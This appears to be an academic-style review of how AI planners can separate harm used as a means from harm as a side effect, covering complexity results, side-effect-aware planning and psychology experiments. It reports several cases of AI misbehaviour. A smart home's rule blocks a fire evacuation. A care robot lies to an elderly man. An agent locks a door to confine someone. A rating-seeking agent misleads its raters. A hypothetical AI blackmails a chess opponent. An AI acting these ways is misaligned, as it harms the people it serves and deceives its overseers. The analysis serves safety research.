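Checking a plan for instrumental harm is *co-NP-complete*. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that lets us confirm it quickly. Here, "no" means that the plan breaks the rule, and the evidence is a harmful effect and a combination of places to delete it. Rerunning the plan with those deletions shows that the goal fails. A "yes" means that no combination of deletions would make the goal fail, and we know of no evidence that would always let us confirm this quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in co-NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class. No such method is known.

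To show this, Lindner and colleagues start from 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some way of setting variables to true or false meets a list of conditions. They sketch how to build a plan in which keeping or deleting an effect sets a variable. The harm in that plan counts as a means if some setting meets all the conditions, so a fast way to check plans would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

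Checking that no reachable outcome is better than the plan's is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP, and researchers think it also includes harder problems. No polynomial-time method is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

The proof uses the fact that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, a 1994 result that *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) also relies on. The proof takes any such problem and adds two actions worth 1 point each. The first is easy, and the agent can take the second only after solving the original problem. The easy action alone is the best plan if and only if the original problem has no solution. Confirming that a simple plan is best may therefore require answering a hard question about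 plans that nobody has proposed.

### What follows from the costs

The two harder checks require different information. To check M for instrumental harm, we need only M and a world model in which we can rerun it. The crash occurs once, so one deletion is enough. To check whether M has the best outcome, we also need to know about W, which takes nine steps and has nothing in common with M. If the agent gained a thousand other ways to start the service, any of them might rank above M, but M would still depend on clinic B's crash.

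A planner that searches at most 4 steps ahead can therefore check its plan for instrumental harm without finding W, but it would have to search much further to check that the plan has the best outcome. An outcome ranker has, by definition, already compared the plan's outcome with the alternatives, so the means check adds little work.

These results describe worst cases for one way of writing down plans, so they don't show that checking a rule about means always takes little computation or that ranking outcomes always takes a lot. Most plans don't repeat a harmful effect dozens of times, and an agent with four options can rank them quickly. Trying every combination takes exponential time, but faster methods may exist. The results also apply only to plans that an agent already has. Finding a plan that passes the check is still a planning problem.

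The classification can also change with the definition. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) shows that, in causal models, deciding whether an act harms someone is *DP-complete*. A problem in DP combines two yes-or-no questions, one where a "yes" can be confirmed quickly and one where a "no" can be. The paper adds that this complexity is unlikely to be a major obstacle in practice.

Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, measured how much computation a related check takes. A plan fails this check if skipping some of the plan's steps would have avoided some harm. A 22-step plan has 4,194,304 combinations of steps to keep or skip. He tested the check on puzzles in which a player pushes crates onto targets and can run over a cat or leave a crate in the path of a train.

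In his third and fourth puzzles, an ordinary search took a few thousandths of a second to find a plan that killed the cat and had a cost of 5. The acceptable plans had a cost of 22. A program that checked only complete plans found one for the third puzzle in less than a second. The fourth puzzle added a train crash that the player could not prevent, so almost every state contained a harm to check. The same program took 13 to 14 minutes on that puzzle and rejected thousands of plans before it found an acceptable one. Programs that ran the full check throughout the search did not finish within an hour.

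Checking at the end was usually faster, partly because doing nothing always satisfies Benninger's rule, so his program could reject most bad plans by comparing them with doing nothing. The rule against instrumental harm has no such shortcut, and Benninger suggests that checking during the search might do relatively better for rules like it. But a check for instrumental harm only has to vary the places where a harmful effect occurs, and there may be far fewer of these than steps in the plan.

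### The smart home that would not evacuate

A rule against harmful means can go badly wrong when it counts every drawback as harm. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. The home controlled the lights and could start an evacuation. In its model, having the lights on had a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe had a value of 10.

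Dennis and Fisher expected the home to respond to a fire at night by switching on the lights and evacuating everyone. In the dark, people could see to leave only if the lights were on. Having the lights on had a negative value and was a means to people's safety, so the rule prohibited the evacuation. The benefit was ten times the harm, but the condition about means ignores amounts, so even a harm of 0.001 would have had the same result.

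Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues at first could not agree on how to fix this. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would be neutral, and the evacuation would not depend on the electricity they used. In the effect-deletion test, we could delete "electricity used" and people would still be able to see.

This solves the problem for the smart home, but the same approach would let plan M pass the check. If a designer rated clinic B's crash as neutral and counted only the patients' longer wait for treatment as harm, the check would find no harm used as a means, because the failover does not depend on the wait.

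The smart home's model used negative numbers for both costs and harms, but it seems better to separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes double effect as a principle about serious harms, such as a death, and an electricity bill isn't one. Even with a separate list of harms, a strict rule would forbid an alarm that frightens people out of bed, because the fright gets them moving. The 5-point penalty from the earlier clinic example would be less rigid, since an evacuation with a total of 9 would still score 4.

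### The verdict depends on the description

The man's death in the footbridge case counts as a means only because we record his being on the track and his being dead as a single fact. As with the trolley on the loop, the answer would change if we recorded the two separately. We could then delete the man's death and leave his body on the track, so his death would count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

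The condition that no action is bad in itself has the same weakness. Sarmiento and colleagues object to models that list a man's death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling the lever look like shooting him. They recommend listing only what the lever does to the trolley and working out the death from there.

The way a model defines actions can change the result of the check. Benninger describes a plan that leaves a crate on the railway when a train comes. If the player had waited instead of making the first move, the remaining moves would have pushed the crate clear. When the model defines a move as "go right", the check detects this alternative, so the harm counts as avoidable. When the model defines the same move as going from one named square to the next, the later moves no longer apply after the wait, because the player is on the wrong square. The check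 then skips them, the train still hits the crate, and the plan can pass.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition for logical models is even more sensitive, because it removes every statement about the things involved in an effect. They point out that this gives odd results when two events share an object. If someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, removing the first event's objects removes the window as well as the bat. The same problem could affect S if a single statement records that the switch powers the machine and cuts off clinic A. Removing every statement about clinic A would then also remove the machine's power, making the outage look like a means. Deleting only the effect avoids this mistake.

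### Adding the check to different agents

A designer can add this kind of check without rebuilding the planner. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, put Lindner and colleagues' checks in a program that wraps around an existing planner. In their example, a care robot gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be decommissioned if his health fails. A reviewer can propose that the robot beg him instead. The program has the planner replan with that change, checks both plans against a chosen principle, and explains why one passes and the other fails.

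*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system built on language models in which a separate judge checks the plan. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the system withholds this explanation from the judge so that a persuasive argument cannot make up for an unsafe plan. The judge looks for harm without distinguishing means from side effects, but a designer could add an effect-deletion test at the same point.

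Suppose we add the check to both agents in the clinic example, and W is unavailable. If the bounded planner finds M first, the check rejects it and the planner continues until it finds S. For an outcome ranker with a harm weight of 1, the check breaks the tie between S and M in favour of S. If S is also unavailable, neither agent crashes clinic B. The agents still differ when W is available. The ranker chooses W, while the 4-step planner stays with S because the check neither widens its search nor makes it give weight to clinic A.

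The check requires information about what the agent is trying to achieve. A planner has an explicit goal, but an outcome ranker has only a score, so somebody has to specify which good facts count as its ends. For agents that only maximize a reward, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest breaking each state into separate facts and adding explicit goal states.

They also argue that nobody can verify from a system's actions alone that it complies with double effect. They imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. Both act identically, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Asking a system about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. The effect-deletion test avoids part of this problem by examining the plan, but somebody must be able to read and rerun that plan.

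Where such a plan exists, the test can enforce the line between means and side effects for both a planner and a ranker, which counts against the view that the line comes from search alone. The test checks edited copies of the plan, which a defender of that view could call a small search. But the copies are the same however many other plans the agent considered, so an agent that had considered every possible plan would get the same verdict on M.

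## What happens to the line as search widens

Plan M relies on clinic B's crash however many other plans the agent has considered. A wider search could still change how often the agent chooses M and whether it treats M differently from S. "Wider search" can mean that the agent considers longer plans, considers more plans, predicts more of each plan's effects, or gives weight to more of those effects. Each of these changes can happen without the others, and they affect the agent's choices in different ways.

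### Longer plans

A planner that looks at plans of up to 4 steps cannot find W, the harmless plan. If we raise the limit to 9 steps, it can find W, but a planner that prefers short plans still takes S or M, which have 3 steps each. A planner that picked at random among the three plans that get the service running would take W one time in three. An agent with a harm weight of 1 switches to W.

For an agent that follows the doctrine of double effect, the line matters less often when the agent can search longer plans, because the traditional doctrine separates S from M only when W is unavailable. An agent that could plan far enough ahead to find a harmless route to most of its goals would seldom have to choose between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It would have no reason to cause clinic A's outage or clinic B's crash, though the outage would still be a side effect and the crash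 a means.

### More candidate plans

Raising the limit on plan length usually adds many plans. With 10 actions available at each point, there are 10,000 sequences of 4 actions and a billion sequences of 9. An agent can also have more plans of the same length to choose from, for example if it gets access to more computer systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 routes to a goal uses harm as a means, and that the routes are independent. A list of 10 routes then has a 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 percent, chance of including at least one such route. For 100 routes the chance is about 63 percent, and for 1,000 it is above 99.99 percent. Real routes often share steps, so they are not independent. If fifty of them begin by crashing clinic B, they should count as closer to one route.

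An agent may have a harmful route on its list and not take it. A planner that takes the first route it finds picks a harmful one 1 time in 100, whether the list has 10 routes or 1,000. The risk grows with the length of the list if harm makes a route more attractive. Suppose every harmful route is shorter than every harmless one, as M is shorter than W. A planner that takes the shortest route then takes a harmful one whenever the list contains one, and the chance of that rises from 9.6 percent with 10 routes to near certainty with 1,000.

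More candidates can also make harm easier to avoid. The agent chooses W over S only if its harm weight is above 0.6. If it found a harmless route with 4 steps, which would score 9.6, it would choose that route over S with any harm weight above 0.1. An agent that cares only a little about the clinics might therefore spare them once it had more options.

The same arithmetic applies to routes that do harm as a side effect. More candidates can change how many harms of each kind the agent causes, but they don't turn one kind into the other.

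### More effects predicted

If the agent's world model has no connection between the power switch and clinic A, adding one turns the outage from an unforeseen harm into a foreseen side effect. At a harm weight of 0, this doesn't change the agent's choice.

Widening the search makes a large difference if the agent gives weight to harm, and this is the strongest argument that the line fades as search widens. A planner can find S without representing clinic A's outage, but it normally can't find M without representing clinic B's crash. A sparse world model is therefore more likely to leave out a harmful side effect than a harmful means.

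Suppose the agent has a harm weight of 1 and its model leaves out clinic A's outage. It scores S at 9.7, W at 9.1 and M at 8.7, so it takes S. An observer would see it cut off clinic A but refuse to crash clinic B, and might conclude that it objects to using harm as a means. Once the model includes the outage, S drops to 8.7 and the agent takes W. If W is unavailable, S and M now tie at 8.7. The agent used to choose S every time, but with better predictions it picks between them at random and crashes clinic B half the time.

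The agent seemed reluctant to use harm as a means only because it overlooked side effects, so the apparent reluctance disappears once it notices them. A separate rule against harmful means would remain, because it applies to M whatever the agent knows about S. Such a rule is more vulnerable to a longer list of candidate plans, which may include a way around it, such as crashing two clinics so that neither crash is strictly necessary.

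### More effects scored

A bounded planner could predict every effect of its plans and still choose between them by length alone. It becomes more like an outcome ranker only when it gives weight to more of those effects. The table shows which plans an agent chooses when it takes the best-scoring one it can find.

| Harm weight | Predicts clinic A's outage | Longest plan considered | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
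| 0 | yes or no | 4 or 9 steps | S or M |
| 1 | no | 4 or 9 steps | S |
| 1 | yes | 4 steps | S or M |
| 1 | yes | 9 steps | W |

The agent reaches W only if it plans far enough ahead, predicts the outage and gives weight to harm. Without the harm weight, the other improvements don't help the clinics. Scoring more effects can therefore protect people, but it gives the agent no reason to treat means and side effects differently.

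### Scoring what other agents can still do

Klassen and colleagues use "side effect" for any change that a planner's goal doesn't specify, and they designed planners that take such changes into account. Their definition covers both clinic B's crash in plan M and clinic A's outage in plan S, so their methods work against both kinds of harm.

The simplest method is to count the facts that a plan changes, apart from those in the goal. This would be a poor guide in the clinic example, because a planner that minimized the count would crash clinic B. S leaves four other facts changed: the machine is powered, the machine is ready, "clinic A off" is true and "clinic A on" is false. M changes only three: "clinic B crashed" is true, "clinic B on" is false and a server is free. W would change eight if each of its first eight steps left one new fact behind.

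Klassen and colleagues therefore also consider how a plan affects other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but not afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even though a different way might. If clinic A could treat its patients using paper records, the outage would disrupt its usual procedure but not prevent treatment.

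The designer lists the goals that count and gives each one a weight, such as the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal. If the list includes each clinic's goal of using its system that day, S and M each have one goal side effect, and W has none.

Klassen and colleagues convert all this into an ordinary planning problem by adding bookkeeping actions with costs. The planner must first reach its original goal and then take an action that ends the plan. To count changed facts, it then marks off each fact, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost complete plan therefore changes the fewest facts. For goal side effects, the planner copies the state it has reached and looks for a way for another agent to reach its goal from there. It then restores the copy and tries the next goal. Each unreached goal adds its weight to the cost.

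The original actions carry no penalty, so this planner would choose W over S for any positive weight on clinic A's goal. Unlike the ranker, it does not weigh extra steps against the harm. But it must still reach its own goal, so without W it would harm a clinic no matter how much weight that clinic had.

In their main example, a robot truck has to drive across a grid to a factory. It leaks oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean at most three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. The raccoon has to change its planned route, so the truck's plan still has a policy side effect on it.

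The oil is a side effect in the stricter sense too, because the truck doesn't need it to reach the factory. The planner that minimized changed facts reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals, while the planner that minimized goal side effects blocked only one.

Klassen and colleagues tested the methods on this problem and eleven others, which they adapted from standard planning benchmarks. Ordinary planning blocked another agent's goal in five of the twelve. Counting changed facts prevented this in four of those five, but not in the wildlife problem. Plans that minimized policy side effects often had far fewer of them than ordinary plans, with one instead of eight in one case, but in some problems they had just as many. Results like these depend heavily on the problems, because a better planner can do little to reduce side effects if the agent cannot undo its actions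 or if every route to its goal gets in someone's way.

The extra scoring slowed planning considerably. Ordinary planning took about half a second on every problem, while the other methods took from about 5 seconds to 164. In one problem, Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant copies of each object. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but finding the plan with the fewest changed facts took 164 seconds instead of 7, not counting almost 50 seconds for the conversion. An agent with a richer world model has more to check, even if most of it is irrelevant.

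Scoring more effects can also create new reasons to do harm. Klassen and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would resist changes that other people make. The experiments avoid this problem because nobody else acts while the planner carries out its plan. But in a shared office, such an agent might lock a door to stop someone moving the furniture, using that person's confinement as a means of keeping the room as it was. Klassen and colleagues also note that somebody could reverse their method to find plans that deliberately limit what others can do.

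### World models learned from data

The clinic example depends on whether the world model includes clinic A's outage. In the past, the same person often wrote a planning problem's model and goal together, and included only the effects that mattered to the task. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this will change as planners use models learned from data.

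They expect learned models to make incomplete goals more common. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about what each action does, and may notice that a moving robot could break a vase. Someone who uses a learned model can skip that work, and may not know which facts the model contains or what a word such as "small" means in it. People without training may also expect the planner to understand unstated rules, such as not injuring anyone, as a human assistant would.

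A learned model may contain facts that the person setting the goal never thought of. An operator might ask only for a running service, without knowing that clinic A shares the service's power supply. If the model had learned this from maintenance records, the planner could predict an outage at the clinic and warn the operator. This works only if training preserves that information, which is why Klassen and colleagues want models to learn more of an action's effects than any single task requires.

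This is a position paper and reports no experiments with learned models. It is convincing about prediction, but a large vocabulary isn't enough to determine which changes are bad. Klassen and colleagues describe some ways to get that information from people. A planner can ask which features of the world it may safely change, or offer several different plans and let the user choose. A user who knows about clinic A might reject S even if the model has no way to represent the outage. Both methods take people's time, and a longer list of candidates takes more.

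### Whether capable agents would rank every plan

If greater capability turned every planner into an outcome ranker, we should expect capable agents to be indifferent between S and M unless somebody gave them a reason to prefer one. But capable planners may not become rankers, partly because comparing every plan is a bad way to use an imperfect score.

An agent ranks plans by estimates of how good they are, and some estimates are too high. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 takes a shortcut that causes serious harm. The world model misses the harm, and the shortcut makes the plan score better than any sound plan. An agent that compares 10 plans has about a 1 percent chance of meeting such a plan, while one that compares 10,000 will almost certainly meet one and choose it because it has the best score. An agent that understood this would look among the kinds of plan it had reason to trust and stop when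 it found a good one, rather than seek the highest score available. People usually choose how to spend an afternoon this way. They think of a few things to do and pick the one they like best.

The harms the ranker misses in this way would tend to be side effects, since a planner usually has to represent the means it relies on. If the number of candidate plans grows faster than the world model improves, a ranker that weights harm heavily may select plans with less predicted harm but more unpredicted harm.

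The problem is worse if the agent's goal is to get a high rating for its plans. An error in the score can then be a means to that goal, because the plan would not get its rating without the error, whereas the same error is an accident if the goal is to keep the service running. An agent that aims for the rating has a reason to search for plans that mislead whoever does the rating.

However, considering only a few plans is not enough to make an agent safe, because safety also depends on how those plans are generated. If training rewarded an agent only for speed, the first two plans it thinks of might be S and M. The agent would then compare only two plans, but training would already have selected strongly for fast ones. A short list also doesn't help if the agent has learned the wrong goal, such as making a status page show that the service is running. It would pursue that goal with all its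 ability, however few plans it compared.

So capable agents may never rank everything, but stopping early does not give them a reason to treat means and side effects differently. A small set of candidates can consist entirely of plans like M. How the set affects the clinics depends on how the candidates were produced and what the agent gives weight to when it chooses among them.

### Hard tasks and strong search

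*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that difficult tasks will bring strong search back, even if designers try to avoid it. Its example is a story about a language model that has no goals or memory and only answers questions. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it to write code for each idea, and run all the code.

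The model produced the program because it was a good answer to the question, though nobody had trained the model to build an agent. In the story, the user wisely does not run the program. In an alternative version, he does, and it grows into a system that keeps improving itself to get more paperclips. On this view, the danger comes from the model being very good at general tasks, which puts harmful solutions within reach.

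The later stages of the story are speculation, but developers now routinely run language models in loops of this kind. The program widens its search only by generating many more candidates than the original answer did. It has no extra means of predicting their effects and gives no weight to harm. Because it tries every idea instead of choosing one, it would almost certainly do some harm if it had 1,000 independent ideas, each with a 1 in 100 chance of using harm.

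*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, about asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expects most of the effective ones to involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. Those values are complicated, and a plan can cure cancer without respecting them. Someone could read the plans and reject bad ones, but they might not recognize a bad plan, and might have to read a great many to find a good one. On this view, most of the difficulty is in searching for a plan that works, whether or not the AI carries it out.

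The harm in such plans could be either a means or a side effect. Taking a resource usually harms its owner as a side effect, as taking the power does in plan S. Disabling a person who might interfere would be harm as a means. A rule against harmful means could therefore stop an agent from attacking its opponents but still allow it to take whatever they depend on.

In a comment on the dialogue, a reader replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and the reader guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He accepted that it might work for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer belongs with that task rather than with chess. Other readers had intuitions about where the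 threshold lies, but nobody gave a way to calculate it.

One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Isolation seems the more useful of the two criteria. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be hard to find, but finding it does not have to take anything from anyone. Chess is safe for a similar reason, as long as the program considers only legal moves. Another commenter imagined an AI that could consider any action that might improve its chances. It might ask its grandmaster opponent about a trip to Madrid, so that he realizes it knows about an affair and loses on purpose. His fear of exposure would be a means to winning the game. The program could find that plan only if it had a wider choice of actions, no matter how much computing power it used to examine legal moves.

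Wentworth's argument also depends on how the search picks plans from the list. If most effective plans are harmful, a search that sampled them at random would usually return a harmful one. A planner trained on examples of how people solve problems, or one penalized for each clinic it damaged, would sample very differently. As with the 1-in-100 figure in the earlier illustration, we can infer little about an agent from the claim about "most plans" until we know how the agent generates its candidates.

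### Whether subgoals protect outsiders

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* argues that subgoals come with limits of their own, whereas all the arguments so far treat a subgoal as something an agent will pursue by any route that works. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if he goes out to buy cocoa powder, he will mind if he breaks the eggs on the way, because he needs them too. Buying cocoa is a subgoal, so he has to pursue it without making the rest of the plan harder. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes the related point that each subgoal in a long chain has to avoid disrupting the goals above it.

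The limits become broader when the agent doesn't know what it will need later. A chef whose goal is the long-term success of a restaurant can't predict tomorrow's orders, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging equipment. He also has to work with other chefs, so he puts the eggs back where they will look for them and leaves the counter clear.

This gives a planner a reason to notice some side effects even if it gives no weight to avoiding harm. If the agent will need data from clinic A next week, cutting off the clinic's system today may interfere with its plan. A longer planning horizon would include more such cases. But the protection covers only what the agent's plans need. The post concedes that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city, and a clinic that plays no part in the agent's later tasks is just as unprotected.

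Clinic B is worse off because its crash is a subgoal of plan M. A requirement not to disrupt other subgoals would protect the crash, much as a causal link does in plan-space planning.

The post proposes extending the protection by dropping the final goal. Some things, such as money and clear counter space, are useful for almost any goal in a restaurant. An agent that avoided interfering with such things anywhere in the world would mostly avoid interfering with other people, whatever they wanted. Electricity and working computers are useful for many goals, so this agent would have a reason to reject both S and M.

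A commenter objected that the other chefs cooperate because they share a goal. He expected an agent with no final goal to fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect people with different aims. He asked whether he would get to spend the money in the agent's pocket. The reply was that the agent could build such things only in ways that left other people's plans intact and made the results available to them. The commenter then restated the idea as a limit on the changes an agent may make, such as requiring them to be local and reversible.

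That version is clearer, but it relies mostly on the limit, which doesn't follow from having subgoals. The cake baker protects the eggs because he needs them, while the proposed agent would have to protect things that only strangers need. Its aim resembles that of the planner that preserves other agents' goals, except that a designer would not have to list the goals. The post leaves the exact form of the limits to future research, and until someone works it out we can't tell whether clinic A would count as protected. If it did, clinic B would too, since the agent would protect both clinics' computers whether or not its plan relied on damaging them.

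## Experiments with people: does the line come from how the mind plans?

A program that plans backward from its goal can set clinic B's crash as a subgoal and search for ways to cause it, unless someone has added a rule against harmful subgoals. People seem to have a similar rule. They can consider only a few of their possible plans, and they judge harm used as a means more harshly than the same harm done as a side effect. Some psychologists think these facts are connected and that the moral line is a by-product of how the mind plans.

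### How large the difference is

Most of the experiments use the two trolley cases, in which a bystander saves five people either by diverting the trolley towards one man (the switch case) or by pushing a man into its path (the push case). *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Cushman, 2014) reports that people rate the switch case at about 4 on average and the push case at about 5, on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely wrong).

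Only part of that gap comes from using the man as a means. The push case also involves shoving somebody, which people object to more than pulling a lever. When researchers remove such differences, a gap of about 0.3 points remains.

They do this with pairs of stories like this one. A boat pilot sees five people drowning in the distance. He can reach them in time only if he accelerates so hard that his one passenger falls off the back and drowns. In the side-effect version, the boat has to speed up quickly, and the jolt throws the passenger off. In the means version, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, so the pilot needs him to fall off. The pilot's action and the way the passenger dies are the same in both versions, but people judge the means version a little more harshly.

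A gap of 0.3 points looks more like a small penalty than a ban. Like the 5-point penalty in the clinic example, it would make someone prefer S to M, but she would still choose M if it were the only way to get the service running.

*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, that is a difference of 1.3 points, far more than 0.3. The difference depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact, so the average mixes the effect of using someone as a means with the effect of personal contact.

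### Directness and the point of intervention

Some psychologists argue that people are really responding to how the agent causes the harm. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron proposed in 2002 that people prefer indirect harm to direct harm. In one of their cases, a missile is about to hit an airliner. People would rather move the airliner behind a small private jet, which the missile then hits, than steer the jet into the missile's path.

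Waldmann and Dieterich, in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, suggest that people's judgments depend on whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim. In one of their stories, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Students tended to favour throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, but opposed throwing one guest onto the bomb. Waldmann and Dieterich think that people concentrate on whatever the agent moves. People compare nine deaths with one if he moves the bomb, but if he moves the guest, they compare that guest's death with his survival and pay less attention to the other nine.

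The guest on the bomb is also a means, so this story alone cannot separate the two explanations. Waldmann and Dieterich therefore ran a second experiment, in which a train is about to hit a bus with ten passengers. In each version, someone can save them, but two passengers in another bus would die. Students rated whether the person should act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes).

| How the ten are saved | Role of the harm to the two | Average rating |
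|---|---|---|
| The train goes onto a side track and hits the other bus | side effect | 4.85 |
| The train goes onto a side track that loops back, and the other bus stops it | means | 4.74 |
| A truck pushes the other bus into the train's path | means | 3.73 |

Moving the victims made a large difference, while using them as a means made almost none. But each version had only about 40 readers, so the experiment could easily miss a true difference of 0.3 points.

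Earlier studies found that people object more to sending the trolley onto the looping track when a man's body stops it than when a weight behind him does. Those studies described the man as a "heavy object" only in the version where he was a means, which may have made the act sound worse.

The boat cases control for both rival explanations, because the pilot acts on the boat in each version and the passenger's death is equally direct. How the agent causes harm matters to people, but it does not explain the whole difference between means and side effects.

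### The line in stories without harm

People also draw the line when nothing important is at stake. In *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, Cushman and Young (2011) gave 20 people stories about life and death, and another 20 people harmless stories with the same structure. In one harmless pair, modelled on the boat cases, a driver speeds off to photograph some seals and loses some seaweed from the back of his boat.

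After each story, participants rated how much the agent had caused the event and how much he had intended it. On both scales, 1 meant "very much", 4 meant "some" and 7 meant "not at all", so a lower rating meant that participants saw the agent as causing or intending the event more.

| Average rating | Event is a means | Event is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stories: intended | 2.88 | 4.03 |
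| Harmless stories: caused | 2.71 | 2.66 |
| Life-and-death stories: intended | 3.76 | 4.43 |
| Life-and-death stories: caused | 2.67 | 3.23 |

In the harmless stories, people thought the agent intended a means more than a side effect, but they did not think he caused it more, and they considered the acts equally permissible. Their judgments of cause differed only when somebody died. Cushman and Young suggest that people had already judged the agent who used someone as a means to be worse, and that this affected how much they blamed him for causing the death. Similarly, people in other experiments held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present.

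With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in perceived cause, but the results count against the idea that people dislike harmful means only because they see them as more direct causes. The results also show that people can recognize a means without planning anything themselves, since the readers were given the finished plan, including its side effects, and still distinguished the means from the side effects.

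In a second experiment, 500 people rated how wrong various acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. In one story, a burglar escapes from a policeman by knocking over a barrel. When the injury is a means, the barrel hits a bystander and the policeman has to stop and help. When it is a side effect, the policeman has to dive out of the way, and the barrel also hits a bystander. In other versions, the burglar tries to do this and fails, or causes the injury by accident.

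| Average wrongness | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The act succeeds | 5.75 | 5.44 |
| The attempt fails | 5.34 | 4.67 |
| The harm is an accident | 2.37 | 2.76 |

People still judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect when the attempt failed and nobody got hurt, but not when the harm was an accident. This fits the idea that they are responding to the agent's plan. In an accident, the harm may help the agent get away, but he did not rely on it when he decided what to do.

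Cushman and Young propose that people see a means as more intended than a side effect, and that they see intended harm as worse. This explanation doesn't require a special moral rule about means.

Cushman later questioned whether the second step is justified here. When people condemn intentional harm, they are usually responding to someone who wanted the harm or knew it would happen. Planned harms tend to be wanted or foreseen, so people may have come to treat planning itself as a bad sign. But a man who locks a meat freezer for the weekend, knowing that his uncle is inside, is alarming even though his uncle's death isn't part of his plan. On this account, people correctly identify which harms are means but may give the distinction more moral weight than it deserves.

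### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks there is a moral rule after all. He compares moral judgment to grammar, which people use without being able to state its rules. Cushman notes that very few people who distinguish between means and side effects can explain why, so such a rule would have to work without their awareness.

In Mikhail's theory, we use one set of rules to work out what somebody is trying to do. If a man in front of a drinks machine reaches for his back pocket, we infer that he wants money to buy a drink. These rules treat a means as a goal, just as a planner treats a subgoal. A second, specifically moral set of rules forbids killing as a goal but permits killing that the agent merely foresees, if it is necessary to save more lives. Since a means counts as a goal, the two sets together forbid killing as a means.

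Cushman objects that a ban like this should produce a sharp boundary, whereas the ratings differ by half a point or less. He also doubts that evolution would favour such a rule, since the victim dies either way.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because very different sets of individual answers can produce the same average. If 95 percent of people saw no difference and 5 percent moved from 1 to 7, the average would rise by 0.3 points. The small gap could therefore come from a few people with an absolute rule or from a slight preference that nearly everyone shares.

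Bénabou, Falk and Henkel found some evidence against the idea that a few people follow a general rule. People's trolley choices did not predict their other choices between ends and means, and the principle they followed seemed to depend on the context. Someone who refuses to push the man may not object to using people as a means in other situations.

### Greene's plan inspector

The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks the line between means and side effects comes from how people plan their own actions. His *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016) reprints experiments from 2009 that he ran with Cushman and others on what they call *personal force*. An agent uses personal force when the force on the victim comes from his own muscles, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a pole. Using a switch to drop someone through a trapdoor does not count, because gravity supplies the force.

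On a nine-point scale of acceptability, people rated pushing the man off the footbridge at about 4, whether the agent used his hands or a pole. They rated dropping him through a trapdoor at about 5, whether the agent stood next to him or far away. Neither touching the victim nor standing near him made a significant difference.

Greene and his colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas, on a scale where 1 meant the act was forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory.

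| Average permissibility | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Using harm as a means lowered the rating by 1.61 points with personal force but by only 0.67 without it. Personal force had no significant effect on ratings of side effects.

Greene and his colleagues think this combination points to the system that plans bodily movements, because that system has to keep track of both the goal and what the muscles are doing to reach it. They propose that, when someone forms a plan, a fast mechanism checks the chain of events from the first movement to the goal, and raises an alarm if the chain includes hurting somebody, especially by force. It does not check the effects that branch off from this chain. A slower process weighs all the plan's good and bad effects, including those that branch off.

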